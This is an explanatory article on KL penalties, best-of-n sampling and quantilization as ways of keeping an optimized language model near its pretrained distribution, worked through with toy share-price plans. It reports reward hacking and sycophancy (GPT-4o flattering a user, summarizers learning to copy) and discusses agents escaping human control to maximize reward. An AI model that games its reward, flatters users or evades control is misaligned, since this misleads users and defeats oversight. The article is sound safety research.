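# Best-of-n sampling, quantilization and other ways to keep an optimized model near its pretrained distribution

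## The pretrained distribution and why optimizers are kept near it

Developers usually build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum posts, mostly written by people. The resulting model writes roughly as its human sources do. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that its answers score better on some measure of quality. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training makes the model more useful and moves its writing away from that of its human sources.

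Several techniques limit how far optimization moves a model from its pretrained distribution. They share the hope that, because people rarely do catastrophic things, a model that predicts people should rarely produce them, and a model that stays close to that predictor should rarely produce them either. How justified this hope is depends on what "close" means and on whether each step of the inference holds.

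### How a next-token predictor comes to resemble people

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output is the product of these. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on training language models from human judgments, start from this rule. For a model ρ, a prompt x and an output y made of n tokens, it is

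ρ(y | x) = ρ(y₁ | x) · ρ(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · ρ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after some prompt, and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, the output "Paris." has probability 0.45. An output of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Any particular long output is therefore rare, even if it is harmless. A behaviour is rare under a model when the total probability of all the outputs that show it is very small.

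The base model is the model produced by pretraining, before any optimization for reward. Its distribution over outputs serves as an imitation prior, a starting point that resembles human behaviour because the model was trained on human text.

A pretrained model's output resembles human text in more than vocabulary. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a text that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it well, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication that people write down. To continue a forum thread, it needs some model of the participants, including their goals and temperaments. The model picks up norms in the same way. If a prompt asks for ways to cover next month's rent, most continuations will include extra shifts, a loan from a relative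 or a talk with the landlord. Robbery will appear occasionally. A plan to crash the currency the rent is due in will almost never appear, because almost nobody has written one as an answer to that question.

The prior also includes human faults. A post by Marks and colleagues includes a story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a man writes a lukewarm reference for a former colleague who is seeking a job he wants himself. Fiction adds worse characters, some of them machines. The same post reports that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips, a stock theme of stories about AI takeover. *Pretraining language models with human preferences* describes ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it. The safety of the imitation prior therefore depends on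 how often it produces such behaviour, which varies with the prompt. For example, an opening that reads like a thriller makes the events of a thriller more likely.

### Why a reward pulls away from the prior

A system cannot directly observe its true utility, which is what its designers want from it. Instead, it optimizes a proxy reward, a score that imperfectly represents true utility. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between answers to predict which answer a person would prefer.

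Flattery is a familiar failure of this kind. People tend to like agreement, so a score built from their preferences can rise as answers become more agreeable and less true. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led to extreme cases. When one user wrote that they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model answered that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that preference data can reinforce such replies if the data give too much weight to support and too little to accuracy.

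Ziegler and colleagues had seen a milder version six years earlier. They used 60,000 human comparisons to train models to summarize articles, and got what they called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The paper suggests that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, so the model learned to copy.

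A reward can also be wrong because it leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives the example of an agent that is meant to make money on the stock market but whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash. The omission does little harm while the agent trades like ordinary investors, who seldom crash markets, but it starts to matter once the agent searches widely for the most profitable strategy.

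Optimization makes such errors worse because it selects for them. A decent proxy and true utility mostly agree on typical outputs of the base model. But while some of the highest-scoring outputs are excellent, others score highly because of a mistake in the proxy. Training that shifts probability towards the highest-scoring outputs makes both kinds more likely. If it goes far enough, true utility falls as proxy reward rises, a regime known as overoptimization.

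### Three measures of how far a model has moved

All the usual measures of how far a model has moved from its reference distribution start from the density ratio, which is an output's probability after optimization divided by its probability under the reference. The reference is whatever distribution a method is meant to keep the model near. If π is the optimized model and ρ is the reference, the density ratio of output y for prompt x is π(y | x) / ρ(y | x). A ratio of 10 means that optimization has made the output ten times as likely. An output's probability is a product over its tokens, so its density ratio is too, and small changes compound. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole output becomes about 130 times as likely.

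The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the optimized model's own outputs:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical.

A maximum-ratio bound is a worst-case guarantee that, for some fixed number M, π(y | x) ≤ M · ρ(y | x) for every output y. The same bound applies to behaviours, since a set of outputs can't become more than M times as likely unless at least one output in it does.

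A toy model asked for a plan to raise a company's share price has only three possible outputs: an ordinary plan, an unusually good one, and one that involves forged accounts.

| Output | Reference ρ | Optimized π | Density ratio | Contribution to KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.56 | −0.294 |
| Very good plan | 0.099 | 0.490 | 4.95 | +0.784 |
| Forged accounts | 0.001 | 0.010 | 10 | +0.023 |
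| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.513 |

The KL divergence is about 0.51 nats, and the smallest M that works is 10. Nearly all of the KL comes from the two respectable plans. Now suppose the pretrained model gives forgery a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the spare probability goes to the very good plan, and the optimized model stays the same. The density ratio of forgery rises from 10 to 10,000, while the KL divergence rises only from 0.51 to 0.58.

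KL still has a real advantage over cruder measures. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it becomes large when the reference makes an action very unlikely and the optimized model does not, even where ordinary distances between the two distributions stay small. In the toy example, raising the probability of forgery from one in a million to one half would add about 6.6 nats for that output alone, but raising it to one in a hundred would add less than a tenth of a nat. A KL limit therefore does much to stop bad outputs from becoming common but little to stop very rare ones from becoming somewhat rare, so it offers little protection if a single instance would be a disaster.

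KL is not strictly a distance, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. In the toy example as tabulated, averaging over the reference's outputs instead gives 0.37 nats. Lambert notes that the usual RLHF penalty averages over the optimized model's outputs, so it is largest where that model puts weight on outputs the reference seldom produces. This order is preferable for safety.

### Near to what?

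"Staying close to human behaviour" can mean staying close to any of at least three things, and a guarantee about one does not automatically hold for the others.

The trusted demonstrators are the people whose behaviour the base model learned to predict. Cohen and colleagues trust them only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, so an accountant who writes dull plans but never forges anything would qualify. If a method could compare a model with these people directly, its guarantee would depend partly on their restraint.

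Nobody can look up the probability that a person would take a given action, but the base model provides an estimate. In unfamiliar situations, it may assign some probability to acts that the demonstrators would never commit, because its training data do not rule them out, and an optimizer can make those acts more likely.

In most pipelines, the reference is a model that developers have already tuned, not the base model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured its penalty against a model that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same choice as common. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Even Ziegler and colleagues, who write about staying near the pretrained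 model, first tuned it on books for their writing-style tasks and sharpened its distribution so that likely tokens became even more likely.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gathered transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability various models assigned to the participants' answers. Base models predicted these answers better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. The gaps were small on average, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models tuned to reason step by step, but they are growing. In the Qwen family of open models, the gap for instruction-tuned versions rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a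 similar shift in prose, away from human text and towards a narrower assistant style.

Answers in a word-recognition task are weak evidence about forgery or sabotage, and a model could become less human-like by becoming more scrupulous. Tuning can also make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, which researchers had tuned on human answers from such experiments, and it predicted people better than its base model did on tasks that were not in its training data. The figures do show that a tuned reference and the imitation prior are different distributions, so treating closeness to the tuned reference as closeness to people requires a separate argument.

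### Two reasons for staying close

The first engineers to penalize KL in language models did so mainly for practical reasons. Ziegler and colleagues write that their penalty keeps the outputs varied, keeps the model within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in the style tasks, keeps the text coherent and on topic. In one experiment, they rewarded continuations of book excerpts for positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews. They write that without a constraint the model would have drifted into incoherent text, since the score didn't require the text to make sense. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* likewise says that one purpose of the penalty is to keep outputs from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on.

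Cohen and colleagues want the same penalty for another reason. They worry about agents capable enough to get near-maximal reward by escaping human control. A familiar policy doesn't do this, so they treat staying close to one as a way to keep such acts improbable.

Both reasons support the same formula, but they can justify different penalties in practice. Engineers can also address an inaccurate reward model by collecting fresh human judgments on the optimized model's outputs and retraining, as Ziegler and colleagues did throughout their summarization runs. Once the reward model is accurate further from the pretrained distribution, the first reason no longer rules out moving the optimized model there, but the safety reason still does. The two reasons can also require penalties of different strengths. An engineer who cares about fluency can read a few hundred samples and see whether the text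 has become incoherent. Those samples would almost certainly contain no instance of an act with a probability of one in a million, whether or not training had just made it a hundred times likelier. A penalty strong enough for good prose may therefore be far too weak for safety, and an engineer could not tell this from reading the samples.

### Four ways to limit the move

A KL penalty in reinforcement learning subtracts β times the logarithm of each output's density ratio from its reward. The density ratio is the output's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference distribution. Quantilization ranks the outputs of the reference distribution by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Conditional training labels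 the training text with tokens that record its reward, then includes the high-reward token in the prompt at inference.

Each of the four methods gives up some reward to stay near the pretrained distribution. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post, describes such compromises as interpolating between imitation and score maximization, and gives an example where the loss is large. Suppose a machine can solve Sudoku, but not in the way that people do. When it imitates a human solver, it will mostly fill in the grid wrongly. A method that can only reweight those attempts within a fixed ratio will mostly fail too, even though the machine is able to solve the puzzle. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, raises a stronger objection to quantilization, which is that it becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful than the model it samples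 from. If that were true of all four methods, they would only be different ways of choosing how much safety to give up for usefulness. To find out whether any of them does better, one has to ask which bad outcomes each method keeps rare, by how much, and on what assumption.

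## KL penalties and the tilted distribution

Without a penalty, the optimal policy in reinforcement learning gives all the probability to the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it happens even when the reward is correct. Even if a score captured human taste perfectly, a model that answered every request for a story with the same top-scoring story would be a poor storyteller. A KL penalty counters this, and Lambert describes it as the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026.

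### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, which the notation omits, the penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here r is the proxy reward, ρ is the reference distribution, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence, in units of reward. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further from the reference improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

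To find the best π, write out the KL divergence and put everything under one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · [ln(π(y) / ρ(y)) − r(y)/β]

The bracket is the logarithm of π(y) divided by ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β). These products do not sum to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution, but dividing by their total Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) turns them into one:

π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the tilted distribution. In terms of π\*, the objective becomes

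J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Since Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are identical, the unique optimum is π = π\*. Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula for π\* without deriving it; Korbak (2024) gives a proof along these lines in *Aligning language models with human preferences*. The last equation also implies that any model's score falls below the best possible score by exactly β times the model's KL divergence from the tilted distribution, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes.

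Only differences in reward affect π\*, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies Z and every output's unnormalized probability by the same factor, which cancels. If one output scores β higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a proxy reward scores the toy model's plans to raise a share price only by how much the price rises. The ordinary plan gets 0, the very good one 0.6 and forging accounts 1.

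| Output | Reward | Reference ρ | π\* at β = 0.5 | Density ratio | π\* at β = 0.1 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 0 | 0.900 | 0.728 | 0.81 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Very good plan | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.266 | 2.69 | 0.635 | 6.42 |
| Forged accounts | 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 5.98 | 0.350 | 350 |

At β = 0.5, the average reward rises from 0.06 to 0.17, the KL divergence is 0.12 nats, and forgery remains rare. At β = 0.1, the average reward is 0.73 and the divergence is 3.2 nats, but about one in three plans involves forgery.

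A still smaller β brings back the collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower limit on the probability of the best option, for a model that chooses among strategies for solving a problem. If that option has reference probability p and beats every other by at least Δ, then

π\*(best) ≥ p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−Δ/β))

In the toy example, p is 0.001 and Δ is 0.4, so at β = 0.03 the optimal policy forges accounts at least 99.8% of the time, even with the KL penalty.

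### The reward as evidence

Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling. The tilted distribution has the same form, with the reference in place of the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues therefore interpret KL-penalized training as approximating a Bayesian update of the pretrained model.

Their appendix shows that this holds literally for rewards that never exceed zero, because the exponential is then a probability. Suppose the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then π\* is the reference distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive, and Z is the chance that a random sample from the reference is inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as corresponding to weak evidence and a modest update. As the penalty approaches zero,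 the update treats the evidence as certain.

This reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method used to reach it. Reinforcement learning is one method. Rejection sampling is another, and it needs no training. It draws an output from the reference, keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. The outputs it keeps follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the toy example, getting one such output takes six draws on average at β = 0.5 and 350 at β = 0.1. These averages equal the density ratio of forgery because forgery has the highest reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states and uses it to simulate reinforcement learning on black-box agents.

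The separation also helps distinguish a training run that fails to reach its target from one that reaches a bad target. At β = 0.1, the toy model's 35% forgery rate is the correct update on misleading evidence, so better training would not help. Calling a reward "evidence" can obscure how misleading it may be. A reward model learns from human comparisons, but its score for an output unlike any in those comparisons is a guess, and the update gives that guess full weight. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point without the Bayesian vocabulary. It argues that the penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not repair the proxy.

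Korbak and colleagues concede that their account is preliminary. It does not explain why average reward in earlier RLHF experiments grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and it offers little help in choosing β.

### The penalty during training

A language model has too many possible outputs to sum over, so developers estimate the penalty from samples. The model being trained generates an output, then it and the reference model each compute the probability of every token in that output. In the implementation that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, each token incurs a penalty of β times the difference between the two log-probabilities, while the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end. A token with probability 0.2 under the trained model and 0.1 under the reference incurs a penalty of 0.69β. If the probabilities are swapped, the token receives a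 bonus of the same size.

Individual samples can give a negative estimate of the KL divergence, even though the divergence itself is never negative. Many training frameworks use an alternative estimator that has the same average and never goes below zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) kept the plain difference in log-probabilities because its method uses the sign to distinguish helpful deviations from harmful ones.

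The penalized reward also changes as the model learns, because it contains the model's own probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, but standard algorithms still work here. Korbak shows that the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero, because the model's probabilities always sum to one.

Engineers choose small values of β. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, people rated the results poorly at β = 0 and at β = 2, and the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, after scaling the reward to a standard deviation of one on the reference model's outputs. If one summary scores a standard deviation above another, the exact optimum multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 22,000 at β =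 0.1 and about 3 × 10¹⁴ at β = 0.03. At those settings the tilted distribution is close to pure reward maximization wherever scores differ much.

Trained models do not necessarily reach the tilted distribution. In the experiment with the Amazon review classifier, Ziegler and colleagues knew the true reward function, so they could estimate the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, their models received clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, so some of their movement away from the reference had not increased reward. Longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the researchers could not draw enough samples to estimate the optimum, as expected given how many samples rejection sampling needs.

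Training can also stop short of the tilted distribution because the network may be unable to represent it, and because the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits the size of each update. Rare outputs also provide little training data. An output with probability one in a million would appear about twice in 2 million samples from the reference, so its reward may hardly affect the result. This can keep a rare harmful output's probability from growing as much as the formula predicts, but the effect depends on the sample size and is not guaranteed.

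### Fixed penalty, target or budget

A fixed β does not fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target and adjusted β during training:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

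"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" adjusts the KL penalty coefficient β during training to keep the model's divergence from the reference near a target. If the target is 10 nats and the divergence is 12, β rises by 2% at each step until the divergence falls. The target was 10 nats in the sentiment task and 6 in the task that rewarded vivid description. Over continuations of 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.42 nats per token, so a typical token in the tuned model's output was about 1.5 times as likely as under the reference.

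Such controllers can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with adaptive control whose reward began to fall midway because the model had moved so far that the penalty dominated the objective. Adaptive control also failed to prevent overshooting in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024). The researchers discarded runs that ended above a KL divergence of 20, a level they associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

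The designer can instead set a hard budget ε on the KL divergence and maximize reward among all models within it. If the optimum uses the whole budget, it is again a tilted distribution, with β set to whatever value makes the divergence equal ε for the given reward. The designer therefore limits the divergence directly, rather than choosing β and letting the reward determine the divergence, as under a penalty.

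A KL budget usually applies to an average over prompts, so a model can far exceed it on some of them. An average of 0.1 nats allows 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred if the model matches the reference on the rest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that developers can likewise solve the penalized problem only on average over prompts. Its exact solution, however, is a separate tilted distribution for each prompt, all with the same β.

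It is unclear how much an explicit KL penalty matters in practice. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, it often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a KL threshold; it can yield more proxy reward at a given KL distance, but no more true reward. Lambert is more favourable, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance but requires more training steps. Some recent large training runs on reasoning tasks omit the penalty.

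### Why the order of the two distributions matters

Researchers call the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ ρ), the reverse KL. Each tenfold fall in an output's reference probability adds 2.3 nats to its log-ratio. If the reference probability is exactly zero, giving the output any probability makes the penalty infinite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such an output stays impossible after training. Neural language models give every token at least a tiny probability, though, so in practice the penalty discourages unlikely outputs without ruling them out.

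The forward KL, KL(ρ ‖ π), averages over the reference's outputs. It is large when the optimized model stops producing things that the reference often produces, and it hardly registers new behaviour. With this penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a different optimum:

π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (λ − r(y))

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that it must exceed the highest reward. In the toy example at β = 0.5, λ is about 1.001, so the denominator for forgery is almost zero and forgery gets a probability of 43%, compared with 0.6% under the reverse KL. Forgery would still get more than 40% if its probability in the reference were one in a billion, because the penalty comes almost entirely from the probability it takes from the other two plans.

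Experiments on the two directions have mostly compared how well each works in training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* got better results in mathematics with the reverse KL, probably because the forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task needed. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) got better results with the forward KL. Its reference was a rough modification of the current model, and the reverse KL made the trained model imitate that reference too closely. Neither result applies to rare harmful outputs, for which the formulas clearly favour the reverse KL.

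### When the penalty limits the density ratio

KL on its own gives no maximum-ratio bound, so it is easy to miss that the exact optimum of the penalized objective can have one. Suppose every reward for a prompt lies between a and a + R. The density ratio of an output under the tilted distribution is exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The numerator is at most exp((a + R)/β). Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the reference, so it is at least exp(a/β). Therefore

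π\*(y) / ρ(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

In the toy example R is 1, so the limit is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The actual ratios for forgery were 6 and 350. The limit holds for every output, however rare, and for any errors in the reward, as long as the reward stays within the range.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit of exp(−R/β), so the optimum leaves some probability on everything the reference does. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that a KL penalty in either direction leaves some probability on wrong answers. If a model is right 20% of the time and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reverse-KL optimum at β = 0.5 is right only 65% of the time.

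A useful bound on the density ratio requires a large β. Keeping every ratio below 1,000 requires a β of at least 0.145 times the range of the reward, and keeping every ratio below 10 requires at least 0.43 times the range. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward range of one unit would give a limit of about 5 × 10²¹, which is too high to rule out anything of interest.

Many rewards have no natural range. The sentiment score that Ziegler and colleagues used was a classifier's log-odds, which can be arbitrarily large, so an output that is overrated enough can take almost all the probability. This matters most when the reward's errors have heavy tails, so that extreme overestimates are not vanishingly rare. Developers can clip the reward, but then an excellent output gets no more reward than one that just reaches the cap.

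A KL budget does not bound the density ratio, even when the reward is bounded, because the designer no longer sets β. Suppose forgery has a reference probability of one in a million and is the only output with any reward. A budget of 0.5 nats then allows the optimized model to produce forgery with a probability of about 5%, a density ratio of about 50,000. The β implied by that optimum is about 0.09, and it would be different for another reward.

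Adding a bonus for varied output can also remove the bound. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) studies an objective whose optimum is proportional to ρ(y)^α · exp(r(y)/(β + γ)), where α = β/(β + γ) and γ acts as the weight on variety. Because α is below one, the density ratio grows without limit as an output becomes rarer under the reference. With α = 0.5, an output with a reference probability of one in a million has its density ratio multiplied by an extra 1,000 before rescaling.

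Even with a fixed β and a clipped reward, the bound holds only for the exact optimum, and a trained model can exceed it while scoring almost as well on the objective. In the toy example at β = 0.5, no density ratio at the optimum can exceed 7.4. If training ends with forgery at 1.5% instead of 0.6%, and the other two plans keep their relative proportions, forgery is 15 times as likely as under the reference, about twice the limit. Yet the objective is only 0.0024 below its maximum, about 5% of what training could have gained over the reference, so an engineer watching the training curve would probably think the run had finished.

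## Quantilization: sampling from the top fraction of the base distribution

A KL penalty gives a useful limit on the density ratio only if the reward has a known range, β is large and training reaches the exact optimum. With Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she proposed in 2015 and published in 2016, the designer sets the limit directly by choosing a fraction q. No output can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, whatever the reward.

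### From imitation to maximization

A q-quantilizer ranks the outputs of the reference distribution by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total reference probability reaches q. It then samples one of them in proportion to their reference probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore samples from the top tenth of the reference distribution. That tenth is measured by probability rather than number of outputs, so a thousand bizarre plans that people almost never propose may take up less of it than one common plan.

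The cut often falls in the middle of an output, or of a group of outputs with the same reward, so the full definition needs a rule for that case. Let A(y) be the reference probability of all the outputs that score higher than y, and let T(y) be that of all the outputs that score the same as y, including y itself. The quantilizer's distribution Q is

Q(y) = ρ(y) / q, if A(y) + T(y) ≤ q

Q(y) = 0, if A(y) ≥ q

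Q(y) = (ρ(y) / q) · (q − A(y)) / T(y), otherwise

Under the last line, outputs at the cut share whatever probability remains, in proportion to how likely the reference makes them.

Suppose the model that plans to raise a share price now has ten plans, and the proxy reward is the predicted percentage rise.

| Plan | Proxy reward | Reference ρ | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
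| Forge the accounts | 30 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Spread a false takeover rumour | 20 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Launch a new product | 12 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sell a loss-making division | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Buy back shares | 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut costs | 8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the dividend | 5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advertise more | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
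| Court new investors | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average proxy reward | | 6.8 | 10.45 | 11.9 | 21 |

At q = 0.2, the first four plans take up 0.15 of the reference probability, which leaves 0.05 for buying back shares and cutting costs. These two plans both score 8 and have a combined reference probability of 0.5, so each gets a tenth of the probability it would get if it were entirely above the cutoff.

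At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the reference distribution exactly. When q is 0.001 or less, it always forges the accounts, as a maximizer would. Even then, it can only choose actions that have nonzero probability under the reference distribution.

Quantilization is a precise version of an older idea called satisficing, which means looking for a plan that is good enough instead of the best one. A plain satisficer may build a maximizer and let it do the work, since that is usually good enough. MIRI points out in its announcement of Taylor's paper that a quantilizer can avoid this. If such plans are rare in the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely choose one.

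### The cost bound

Let c(y) be the hidden cost of an output y, the amount by which its true utility falls short of its proxy reward. Assume for now that this cost is never negative. Taylor's bound is that a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference distribution.

The proof is short. Every line of the definition gives y either ρ(y)/q or something smaller, so Q(y) ≤ ρ(y)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(y), which is not negative, and summing over all outputs gives

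Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ρ(y) · c(y)

The proof does not depend on what the costs are or which outputs have them, so the designer does not need to list the possible disasters in advance. For example, if c is 1 for every output that involves fraud and 0 for the rest, the bound limits how often fraud occurs.

In the example, suppose that forgery has a hidden cost of 100, the false rumour has a hidden cost of 10, and the other plans have none. The reference's expected cost is then 0.19. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is 1.9, exactly ten times as much. The bound is tight here because the harmful plans also have the highest proxy rewards. If they had scored worst, the quantilizer would never have chosen them.

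Subtracting these costs from the average proxy rewards gives a true utility of 6.6 for the reference, 9.5 at q = 0.2, 10.0 at q = 0.1 and 2.0 at q = 0.01. Full maximization gives −70. Lowering q helps as long as the proxy reward grows faster than k/q, where k is the reference's expected cost. If the ten plans had nearly equal proxy rewards, moving away from imitation would gain little, and q = 1 would be best.

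### Why no other policy does better

Many policies keep the density ratio below 1/q. By Taylor's second theorem, no policy gets more proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same worst-case guarantee if the designer knows only that the cost is never negative and that its expectation under the reference distribution is at most k.

A policy π has its highest density ratio, M = π(y\*)/ρ(y\*), at some output y\*. The worst possible cost function is zero everywhere except at y\*, where c(y\*) = k/ρ(y\*). Its expected value is k under the reference distribution ρ, as required, and k · π(y\*)/ρ(y\*) = k · M under π. No allowed cost function gives π a higher expected cost, because no output has a ratio above M. For a given k, a policy's worst-case expected cost therefore depends only on its highest density ratio.

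To get the most expected proxy reward without giving any output more than M times its reference probability, a policy should give the highest-reward output M times its reference probability, then do the same for the second highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/M.

The tilted distribution, the optimum under a KL penalty, gains less reward than a quantilizer under the same limit on how much more likely any plan can become. In the earlier example with three plans, tilting at β = 0.5 made forgery 5.98 times as likely and raised the average reward from 0.06 to 0.17. A quantilizer with q = 1/5.98 makes forgery just as likely as tilting does, but reaches an average reward of 0.36. To do so, it moves much further from the base distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.75 nats instead of 0.12. The tilted distribution gives the highest average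 reward for a given KL divergence, so the better choice depends on whether the designer cares about the average shift in probabilities or the largest one.

A similar argument explains why quantilizers don't also discard the very top of the list, where outputs look too good to be true. Discarding forgery and the rumour would help in the ten-plan example, but the theorem concerns a designer who doesn't know where the costs are. For that designer, cutting off the top gives up reward without lowering the worst-case cost, because the costs could all lie in the outputs that remain. A designer with reason to think the proxy is least accurate at the top knows more than the theorem assumes, and can do better with a different rule.

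Randomness also matters, because a policy that always gives the same output y has a density ratio of 1/ρ(y) on it, which can be very large. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applies this to methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to human demonstrations. If the actions form a continuum, such as the possible angles of a steering wheel, each exact action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so a method that picks a single action has no guarantee.

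### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it is useful only when that cost is low. If people cause a certain disaster once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer over their behaviour causes it at most once in ten thousand. If the base distribution is a model that causes the disaster once in fifty attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer might always cause it. Finding a base distribution safe enough for the bound to be useful is a separate problem.

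Costs must also be non-negative, so the proxy may overrate outputs but not underrate them. For the case where costs can be negative, Carey writes true utility as the proxy reward plus an implicit reward that the designer left out, and assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k over the human demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher who forgets to mention something will still tend to demonstrate it.

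If the implicit reward can never exceed some cap C, a quantilizer's true utility is at least

(average proxy reward under Q) − k/q − C · (1 − q)/q

With C = 0, this is Taylor's bound. Raising the cap C above zero weakens it quickly. At q = 0.1, letting each plan be up to one point better than its score lowers the guarantee by nine points. This happens because benefits the score leaves out can now offset large harms in the demonstrators' average. The quantilizer may make those harms ten times as frequent and drop the outputs that brought the benefits.

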